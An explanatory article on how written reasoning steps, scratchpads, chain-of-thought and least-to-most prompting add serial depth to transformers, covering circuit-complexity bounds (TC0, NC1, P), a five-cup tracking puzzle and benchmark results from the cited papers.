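# How Scratchpads, Chain of Thought and Adaptive Computation Add Depth to Transformer Reasoning

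## What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it runs each token through the same fixed stack of layers. Some problems take many steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, and a long enough problem can require more steps than the stack provides. Researchers have tried several ways of giving the model more steps. The best known is chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A scratchpad is an older, more structured version of the same idea. Other methods run the model's layers several times, or train the model to decide when to stop computing, which is called adaptive computation. All of these methods add depth, which is easiest to explain by looking at a single run of the model.

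### Inside the forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers to produce the next token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of what these networks can and cannot compute, describes it formally. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the sequence. Each layer then takes the whole sequence of vectors and returns a sequence of the same length.

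A layer has two parts. In the attention part, the model computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. Information moves between positions only through attention. Text-generating models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini also apply a mask, so each position can attend only to itself and the positions before it. The second part, a small feed-forward network, transforms each vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a token, appends the token to the text and starts again.

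Because of the mask, later text can't change the keys and values of earlier positions, so the software stores them in the KV cache. For each new token, the model then computes only one new column of vectors. The cache holds exactly the keys and values that a fresh pass over the whole text would produce, so it saves a great deal of computation but adds no reasoning steps.

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many serial steps it can compute in one pass, where a serial step is an operation that cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. Each layer handles all positions at once, and a vector that comes out of layer 5 depends only on vectors that came out of layer 4 at the same position or earlier ones. A chain of serial steps can therefore lengthen only by going up through the layers, and each layer adds a small fixed number of steps. A model with 40 layers has the same maximum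 chain length whether the prompt is ten tokens long or a hundred thousand. The longer prompt adds width, meaning more computation in parallel at the same depth.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures depth as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, each combining at most two numbers. Adding T numbers then takes about log₂(T) rounds, because each round adds the numbers in pairs, and attention involves sums over all T tokens. For a model with L layers and vectors of length D, one pass has a depth of O(L(log T + log D)). For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the depth is at most 11,322 + 20·log₂(T), so doubling the prompt length raises this bound by only 20 operations. These are upper bounds on arithmetic depth, and a single useful step of reasoning may take many such operations.

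A model's effective depth is the longest chain of serial steps it can carry out before its final answer, counting every pass and every loop. If the model must answer immediately, its effective depth is the depth of one pass. Composed tasks, in which the output of one subtask, or hop, is the input of the next, are hard for such a model. Naming the birthplace of a novel's author, for instance, takes two hops, from the novel to its author and from the author to the birthplace.

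### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Given n instructions of the form "swap the cups in places 2 and 3", the task is to find where the ball ends up. Suppose there are eight swaps: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 1–5, 1–3, 2–3, 2–5. Someone who follows the ball finds it in places 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 3, 2 and finally 5. This takes eight steps, and each must finish before the next can start.

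A group of people working at the same time can find the ball faster by combining the swaps first. The first two swaps together make one rule: whatever is in place 1 goes to 3, 2 goes to 1, 3 goes to 2, and the rest stay put. Four people can each merge one pair of swaps into such a rule. In a second round, two people merge the four rules into two. The rule for the first four swaps sends place 1 to place 5, and the rule for the last four leaves place 5 where it is. A third round merges these two rules and puts the ball in place 5. Eight swaps take three rounds, and n swaps take about log₂(n), which is ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. The method needs more width, since the first round has n/2 merges side by side.

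A transformer is well suited to the second method, because attention can bring neighbouring rules together at every position at once. But each round uses some layers. Merging three or four rules at a time would reduce the number of rounds, but the number would still grow with n, so a model with a fixed number of layers could handle every n only by using a different kind of shortcut.

Such shortcuts exist with fewer cups. With two cups, it is enough to count the swaps, because the ball is back where it began after an even number, and a transformer can count across the whole list at once. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a more general finding by Liu and colleagues from 2023, that constant-depth shortcuts exist whenever the possible rearrangements form a solvable group. Roughly, a solvable group can be broken into pieces in which order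 does not matter. The rearrangements of three or four cups form solvable groups but those of five do not, which is why the example has five cups.

### TC0, NC1 and P

To ask precisely whether a shortcut exists, complexity theorists model parallel computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates with no loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Theorists then study how size and depth grow with n.

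Kolaitis and Sengupta define TC0 as the class of problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size whose depth stays constant as the input grows. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can take any number of inputs. Majority gates can count, so the puzzle with two cups is in TC0.

NC1 allows somewhat more depth. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines NC1 circuits as having two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input size. Such a circuit can carry out the merging in pairs. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so a small block of gates of fixed size can do each merge, and log₂(n) layers of these blocks are enough.

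P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n. It contains NC1, which contains TC0. The cup puzzle is in P, because a computer can solve it by following the ball through the list. In a harder version, the number of cups grows with the list, several balls are hidden, and the swaps are conditional, such as "swap places 3 and 7 if there is a ball in place 12". Merging in pairs is no longer practical, because the rule for a stretch of instructions would have to cover every possible arrangement of the balls. A conditional swap is a universal logic gate (the Fredkin gate), so this version is as hard as any problem in P.

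David Barrington proved in 1989 that composing a list of rearrangements of five objects is complete for NC1, which means that one can rewrite any problem in NC1 as a problem of this kind. Following a single ball in the plain five-cup puzzle is no easier, because one can run a fast method for one ball from all five starting places at once to find the full rearrangement. Restricting the list to swaps changes little, because any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps. So if constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size could track the ball for every n, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1.

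### The bound on a single pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) placed transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision inside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit the result to that paper and later work by Lena Strobl and David Chiang.

It depends on three assumptions. The numbers of layers and attention heads stay fixed as the input grows. Every number inside the model has O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, where n is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, log₂(n) is about 20, so this is roughly enough precision to write down a position in the text. Attention is either softmax, as in real models, or "average-hard", which spreads the weight evenly over the highest-scoring positions.

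Precision matters most here. With unlimited precision a transformer can compute much more, though Kolaitis and Sengupta note that researchers widely regard this as unrealistic. With a fixed number of bits, as on actual hardware, the upper bound drops to AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. Such a model cannot even spread its attention evenly over an input of unlimited length. Assuming O(log n) bits therefore gives the transformer more power than fixed precision does. The survey states the bound for models without a mask, but it also holds for a single pass with one, because a mask only removes terms from the sums.

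The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. The hardest operation to replace is attention's average over n positions, which majority gates can compute in constant depth. Each layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, and stacking a fixed number of them keeps the depth constant. A depth of O(L(log T + log D)) does include log T rounds, about what the cup puzzle needs, but the model uses those rounds for additions inside attention and cannot use them to merge swaps instead. The bound is tight if the vectors may grow polynomially with the input, since Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that transformers with O(log n) bits can then compute everything in TC0.

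The bound applies as n grows without limit, and for any single n some fixed depth is enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window, the longest text a model can take in. Eighteen rounds of pairwise merging would cover a list of that many swaps, and large models have dozens of layers, so the theorem does not rule out a present-day model tracking the ball through everything it can read. But training may not produce the merging procedure. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, trained models tend to pick up shortcuts that work at the lengths they trained on and fail beyond them. Only measurement can establish how many hops current models manage without writing anything.

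### Are TC0 and NC1 different?

If one pass stays inside TC0, the cup puzzle is complete for NC1, and the two classes differ, then no fixed-depth transformer can solve the puzzle for every n. As of early December 2026, there is no known proof that the classes differ or that they are equal. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed even whether TC0 equals P as an open question, which a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would have settled. Results from November, such as those in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), are still conditional on the two classes differing.

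Known techniques are far from proving that some problem in NC1 can't be solved by threshold circuits of any constant depth and polynomial size. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes the current frontier as proving this for an explicit function at depth two. The best lower bounds listed in *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) are about n^2.5 at depth two with unrestricted weights and about n^1.5 at depth three with polynomial weights.

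This may well change, given how much complexity theory has advanced this autumn. In November an AI system at Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1. But Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), reported that OpenAI had proved a lower bound on matrix multiplication that he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Long-standing conjectures have also turned out to be false, including one that many other hardness results depended on, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

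If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the bound on a single pass would still hold, since its proof doesn't use the conjecture that they differ. The cup puzzle would no longer work as the example, because constant-depth circuits could track the ball at any length, and a fixed number of layers with wide enough vectors could imitate those circuits. The argument for extra depth would then have to rely on problems like the conditional shuffle and on the weaker conjecture that TC0 ≠ P.

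### The token loop and the layer loop

There are two places to add depth to a transformer without building more layers. One is the token loop, which every text-generating model already has. The model writes a token, and the next pass takes it in at the first layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through this loop. The KV cache does not provide another route, because a new position at layer 6 can use what earlier positions had computed by layer 6, but not what they computed later, in layer 40. In the cup puzzle, a model that writes down the ball's place after every swap only has to carry out one swap per pass. With enough written tokens, the upper limit on what a transformer can compute rises from TC0 to as high as P.

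The other is the layer loop, in which the model runs the same block of layers repeatedly within a single pass. Each repetition passes on the vectors at every position, whereas the token loop passes on only one token. Each repetition can also do another round of merging at every position. For the list of eight swaps, a model that writes down the ball's place after each swap needs eight rounds of the token loop. A model that merges the swaps in pairs needs only three rounds of the layer loop, but it leaves no written record of where the ball has been.

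## Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

The token loop adds useful depth only if the model writes something helpful before it answers. In 2021, researchers usually tested models on arithmetic and code by asking for the answer immediately, and the models did badly. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) partly attributed these failures to making the model answer in a single forward pass. They kept the architecture the same but had the model first write out the steps of the calculation in text they called a scratchpad.

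### Long addition, polynomials and programs

For addition, the scratchpad follows the method that children learn at school. In the format that Nye and colleagues used, the working for 478 + 256 looks like this, with C standing for the carry:

```
4 7 8 + 2 5 6 , C: 0
4 7 + 2 5 , 4 C: 1
4 + 2 , 3 4 C: 1
, 7 3 4 C: 0
0 7 3 4
```

On each line, the model removes the last digit from both numbers, adds those two digits and the carry, and puts the new digit after the comma. The spaces make every digit a separate token. To write a line, the model has to add one column and copy the rest from the line above, which it can read through attention. Because each written digit is discrete, small numerical errors inside the model don't build up from line to line.

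The researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on one task) on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. The models had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts in training. Models above a certain size learned addition with a scratchpad, but even the largest failed to learn it without one. On longer sums, of numbers with nine and ten digits, larger models with a scratchpad did better than smaller ones, while all the models without a scratchpad failed completely.

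Constant-depth circuits can add two numbers of any length, so the TC0 bound doesn't explain this failure. A single pass could in principle add them, but training on answers alone didn't produce a model that does.

The gain from scratchpads came from writing the steps at the time of answering, rather than from the extra information they provide during training. Nye and colleagues tested this by taking models that had learned to add with a scratchpad and training them to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never trained with one.

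For polynomials, the model had to evaluate expressions such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at a given x, and the scratchpad listed the value of each term before the total. For programs, the model had to predict the output of Python code, and the scratchpad was a trace that alternated between the next line to run and the values of all the variables. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Few-shot" means that the prompt contained only a few solved examples and the model had no further training.

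| Task | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, few-shot (137 billion parameters) | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Polynomials, fine-tuned (8 billion parameters) | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Artificial programs, few-shot | 11 | 26.5 |
| Artificial programs, fine-tuned | 20 | 41.5 |
| Human-written programs, fine-tuned on 374 tasks | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Human-written programs, 17,000 more programs in training | 5.1 | 17.3 |

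The few-shot score on artificial programs depends on lenient marking, because the model kept giving its result under the wrong variable name. On human-written programs, the scratchpad at first did worse than direct answering. It helped only after the researchers had the model write thousands of extra programs, ran them and trained on the traces. With millions of further examples from other sources, the scratchpad score reached 26.6%, but the researchers reported no direct-answer model trained on the same data. The fairest comparison is probably between each method's better score on the first two training sets, which was 17.3% for the scratchpad and 10.3% for direct answering. All of these tests left out programs whose traces exceeded 512 tokens.

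### Worked examples in the prompt

A scratchpad needs a format designed for the task and, to work well, training on it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did without both. They put a few solved problems, called exemplars, in the prompt and wrote out the reasoning in ordinary language. The model then imitated the exemplars when it came to a new problem. Their opening illustration, slightly shortened, compares this with a standard few-shot prompt:

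| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar: question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Exemplar: answer | The answer is 11. | Roger had 5 balls. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many are there? | The same |
| What the model wrote | The answer is 27. | They had 23 and used 20, so 23 − 20 = 3. They bought 6, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

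The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps. The researchers wrote eight exemplars by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic benchmarks. They tried models of very different sizes, among them OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved:

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompt | Chain of thought |
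|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The largest PaLM narrowly beat the previous GSM8K record of 55%, set by a GPT-3 fine-tuned on math word problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers. Chain of thought lowered the accuracy of models below about 10 billion parameters, because they wrote fluent but illogical chains. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain of thought improves accuracy only at around 100 billion parameters. That was true of the models of 2022, but models with 7 billion parameters from 2024 solve 80 to 90% of GSM8K with written steps.

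The gain also depended on how many steps a problem took. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt. On MultiArith, whose problems take several operations, its score rose from 42.2% with standard prompting to 94.7% with chain-of-thought prompting. This is consistent with written steps adding serial computation that a single pass lacks, although harder problems also leave more room for improvement.

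The researchers also tried two artificial tasks in which they could set the number of steps. In one, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The exemplars all used two-word names. With chain of thought, the largest PaLM solved nearly all two-word names, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, while standard prompting failed on the longer names. Writing out the steps therefore let the model handle names longer than those in the exemplars, though less reliably with each extra word.

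### Three tests of why it works

A chain of thought contains an equation, gives the model more tokens to compute with, and brings relevant knowledge into the text. Wei and colleagues ran three ablations, each keeping one of these ingredients and removing the others. On GSM8K, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 6.5% with the standard prompt and 14.3% with the full chain of thought.

With exemplars that gave only an equation before the answer, the model scored 5.4% on GSM8K, so writing down the equation can't be what helps there. On easier sets, where a problem takes one or two steps, the equation alone brought much of the gain. The researchers think GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one go. In one of their examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which takes a quarter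 of the minutes instead of the points. The left side happens to equal 9, the correct total, so the model also got the arithmetic wrong. Part of the trouble may be that an equation leaves all the arithmetic to the end.

Another set of exemplars replaced the reasoning with as many dots as there were characters in the equation. The score was 6.4%, no better than with the standard prompt. So extra tokens alone are not enough, at least for a model that wasn't trained with them. This fits the account of the token loop, since a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result into the next pass.

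The last ablation put the reasoning after the answer. The score was 6.1%, and on the task of joining last letters it was zero, against 77.5% with the reasoning first. If the exemplars helped only by reminding the model of relevant facts and methods, the order should hardly have mattered. The model has to write the reasoning first so that it can use it to get the answer.

The differences on GSM8K are small in absolute terms because LaMDA was weak at these problems, but they are many times larger than the variation between runs. PaLM also got no real gain from the dots or from reasoning written after the answer. The ablations don't establish that the written reasoning accurately describes the model's computation. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that ended in correct answers on GSM8K and found sound reasoning in all but one or two. They warned that a model can much more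 easily reach the right answer through bad reasoning on multiple-choice questions.

### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the exemplars too. They prompted the model twice. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step". The second prompt repeated the first prompt and the model's response, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" so that the model would finish with a number.

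| Prompt (GPT-3, text-davinci-002) | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, direct answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| 8 exemplars with bare answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| 8 exemplars with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised accuracy far more than eight solved examples without reasoning, and came fairly close to eight examples with reasoning. The model could evidently already solve such problems in steps and only needed to be prompted to do so. The wording mattered a good deal, and only phrases that led the model to write out steps helped. Of 16 phrases tested on MultiArith, "Let's think" reached 57.5% accuracy, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly below using no phrase at all.

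In another task, similar to the cup puzzle, the model reads how three objects change places and has to say where one of them ends up. It was right 31.3% of the time when answering directly, about the same as guessing among three options, and 52.4% of the time with written steps. A constant-depth shortcut exists for three objects, so here too the direct answers fell short of what a single pass can do in theory. The sentence brought no gain on commonsense questions, and on one set accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Sometimes the model reached the correct answer, kept going and switched to a wrong one.

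### Least-to-most prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting does worse on problems that are longer than its exemplars, as composed tasks usually are. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) presents a variant designed for such problems. The model first splits the problem into a list of simpler ones, then solves them in order. Each new prompt contains the earlier questions and their answers.

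For joining last letters, the model splits a list of words into its first two words, its first three and so on. Since it already has the result for the shorter list, each step appends just one letter. With exemplars of two and three words, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got these percentages right:

| Words in the list | Standard prompting | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
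| 6 | 0 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

If mistakes at different letters are independent, the least-to-most scores correspond to about 98% accuracy per letter at every length, while the chain-of-thought scores correspond to about 96% at four words and 91% at twelve. Chain-of-thought accuracy probably falls because the ordinary chain finds all the letters and then joins them in a single step, which gets bigger as the list grows. With least-to-most prompting, a longer list adds more steps of about the same size.

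Least-to-most prompting had its largest advantage over chain of thought on SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a series of actions. On the version that tests longer series than those in the training cases, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain of thought 16.2%. On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting was only slightly better, at 62.4% to 60.9%. Most of that difference came from problems with five or more steps, where it scored 45.2% and chain of thought 39.1%. On two-step problems, it did slightly worse than chain of thought.

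Lists and SCAN commands are easier to break down than word problems. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems it had previously failed when a person broke them down. They also found that exemplars for breaking down one kind of problem don't work well for another. The remaining difficulty was choosing the steps, which generating more tokens does not resolve.

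### When models stopped needing the prompt

By 2025 the leading models wrote long chains of thought without being prompted, because developers had trained them to with reinforcement learning. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested chain-of-thought prompts on such reasoning models and found negligible benefit, while the time to answer grew by 20 to 80%. Models without this training still gained modestly on average, but their answers varied more. The tests date from June 2025, several generations of models ago, but there is little reason to expect newer reasoning models to need the prompt more.

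*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed comparison on GSM8K, using three small models from 2024. The exemplars in the table come from the GSM8K training set, and the column gives the best score achieved with any number of them.

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Exemplars with reasoning |
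|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B, trained for mathematics | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Llama still gained 14 points from the sentence. In one example it gave a wrong answer, worked out the right number and then returned to its first answer, much as one would expect from the ablation with late reasoning. Mathstral and Qwen2.5 gained about 2 points from the sentence, and the exemplars made them worse. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating someone else's style and format distracts a model that already has its own way of working. When the exemplars were the model's own solutions, written after the same sentence, Mathstral and Qwen2.5 did about as well as with the sentence alone. Larger models may behave differently, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmark scores that rest on human-written exemplars.

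Many models write out steps even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for only the final answer. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies still ran past 16 tokens, and most of those contained reasoning. When the prompt didn't say whether to show working, nearly all replies were that long. To force a direct answer for comparison, the researchers wrote its opening words themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens.

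The measured benefit of step-by-step prompting for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model run with its reasoning mode off, depends heavily on the baseline. On 398 competition mathematics problems, "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy by 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points over forcing the model to answer without writing steps. The first gain is small because the model writes steps on most problems even when asked only for the answer. The second gain is much larger because the steps themselves help a great deal. The current flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off, so measuring what they can do in a single pass requires some similar way of forcing the answer.

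The early results hold up better than this might suggest because the baseline used by Wei and colleagues included exemplars with bare answers, which discourage long replies. In tests by Ariel and colleagues, five such exemplars cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. The claim that larger models gain more from chain of thought is less well supported. In competition mathematics, it held for seven of eight model families when the researchers asked for a direct answer, but for only four when they forced one.

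## Why written steps add serial depth

When Wei and colleagues had models give their reasoning after the answer, the benefit of chain of thought disappeared. Reasoning has to come first because a model can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as a token and reading that token as input. Suppose a 40-layer model works out something useful in layer 38. Unless it writes the result down, it has only two layers left to build on it, at that position or any later one.

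If the model writes the result down, the next pass reads it at the first layer and can use all 40 layers to work on it. A model that writes 100 tokens before its answer makes 101 passes, so a chain of dependent operations can run through up to 4,040 layers instead of 40. The model reaches that limit only if each token depends on the one before. If it recites a memorised sentence of 100 tokens, it makes the same number of passes but gains hardly any useful depth.

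Each written token carries little information back to the model's first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the vector used to produce it holds thousands of numbers.

### One swap per pass

In the cup puzzle, the model can write the ball's place after every swap:

| Pass | Place in the latest token | Swap to apply | Place written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2 |
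| 2 | 2 | 2–3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3–4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4–5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1–5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1–3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2–5 | 5 |

Every pass does the same small job, however long the list is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for this job. The current place is the token that the pass has just taken in. To apply the swap, the feed-forward network only needs a table with 50 entries, one for each combination of the five places and ten possible swaps.

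Finding the right swap is harder, because on the sixth pass the model has to look up the sixth swap. It can count passes by spreading its attention evenly over a start marker and the tokens written so far. If the marker has the value 1 and everything else has the value 0, the average is one divided by the number of tokens. Each swap's position in the list gives a similar fraction. The model then needs the position whose fraction equals its own, but attention favours large dot products, which is not the same as favouring equal numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore turn each number v into a vector of length 1:

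φ(v) = (v, 1, −v, −1) / √(2v² + 2)

The dot product of φ(v) and φ(w) is the cosine of the angle between the vectors (v, 1) and (w, 1), so it equals 1 only when v = w. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that transformers already contain, can compute φ.

The same construction works for any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input from left to right and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cup puzzle is an automaton with five states. The yes-or-no problems that such machines can solve are called regular languages.

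### What each number of steps makes possible

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. A transformer can imitate a Turing machine even though the transformer can't erase tokens it has written. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token records the changes made in one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To recover the symbol in the current cell, the transformer's next pass adds up all the moves so far to locate the cell, then finds the latest token that records a write there. If a Turing machine solves a problem in t steps, a transformer can solve it with about t written tokens.

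A Turing machine can also simulate a transformer that writes t tokens. It runs n + t passes, each attending to at most n + t positions, so the time it takes grows roughly as n² + t². If t is polynomial in n, each can simulate the other in polynomial time, so such transformers solve exactly the problems in P.

These constructions use numbers with O(log(n + t)) bits and attention that spreads evenly over the highest-scoring positions. They also need layers that can normalise a chosen part of their input vector instead of all of it, which is a slight change to standard transformers. The Turing machine construction also needs a second change, which prevents positions from attending to themselves. The upper limits hold with or without these two changes.

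Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, imitated circuits instead, with one written token per gate. They store the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark positions. Each vector gives the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward network applies the gate, and the model writes the result. A fixed number of bits per number is enough, although the vectors must grow in proportion to log n so that the model can tell positions apart. Because the wiring differs for each input length, this construction needs a separate model for each length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's uses one model for all of them.

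Guhao Feng and colleagues studied more specific problems in 2023, including arithmetic and dynamic programming, in which a program fills in a table whose entries depend on earlier ones. Written steps suit both because a model can rewrite 2 × (3 + 4) as 2 × 7 and then as 14, or write out the table one entry at a time. Li, Liu and colleagues note that one of the problems Feng's team studied is as hard as any in P.

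| Written steps | What a transformer can compute | Main assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | O(log n) bits | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | O(log n) bits | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| About n | All regular languages and everything a Turing machine does in linear time, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | O(log n) bits, averaging attention, modified normalisation | Merrill and Sabharwal |
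| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | As for n steps | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| T (polynomial in n) | Everything that a circuit with T gates computes | Fixed number of bits, a separate model for each n | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can compute | O(log n) bits, softmax attention | Kolaitis and Sengupta |

About log n steps add so little because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only about n chains of log₂(n) tokens. For each chain, the circuit checks whether the model would have written every token in it, and it takes the answer from the chain that passes. There are 2ⁿ chains of n tokens, too many for a circuit of polynomial size to check this way.

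Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. The first was adding numbers modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel. The second was composing rearrangements of five objects. The third was iterated squaring, in which the model repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. Cryptographers conjecture that no parallel method is much faster than squaring step by step, although the primes here were below 1,000, too small for the conjecture to apply strictly. The fourth was evaluating a circuit, which is as hard as any problem in P.

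The models solved the rearrangement task with written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed at around 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. On iterated squaring, a single layer was enough once the model could write down each square. To check whether the steps had helped only by providing more information in training, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions, where the model couldn't read its own predictions back. On the three serial tasks, these models did worse than those with written steps, especially when they had few layers.

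### How many steps a problem needs

More steps allow a transformer to solve more problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that if a budget of r(n) steps is at least the input length n, raising it to any power above 1 makes new problems solvable. For example, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 steps but not with any fixed multiple of n.

The proof relies on a classical theorem that Turing machines with more time can solve more problems. Translating between transformers and Turing machines adds considerable overhead, so this theorem alone only separates t steps from t⁹. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues suppose that a small increase in steps doesn't let transformers solve any more problems. They then pad the input with blank symbols, which makes a large step budget small relative to the input length, and apply the supposition again.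 Repeating this eventually contradicts the separation between t and t⁹. The result guarantees that some problems need the extra steps, but it doesn't establish how many steps a familiar task takes.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) found minimum chain-of-thought lengths for particular tasks. One of these is parity, deciding whether a string of n bits contains an even or odd number of ones. A model can solve it in n steps by writing the running parity after every bit. Amiri and colleagues proved that if each attention head attends to only one position at a time, the chain must have at least some fixed fraction of n steps.

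The proof that a short chain of thought can't compute parity starts by fixing a small share of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to known positions. Every value inside the model then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is short compared with the input, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, and therefore the answer, while most of the input can still vary. But parity depends on every bit, so a short chain can't give the right answer.

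The same argument covers all regular languages. Such a transformer answers in one pass if the language is in AC0, and otherwise needs a number of steps proportional to n. Multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether two points in a network are connected also need at least linearly many steps.

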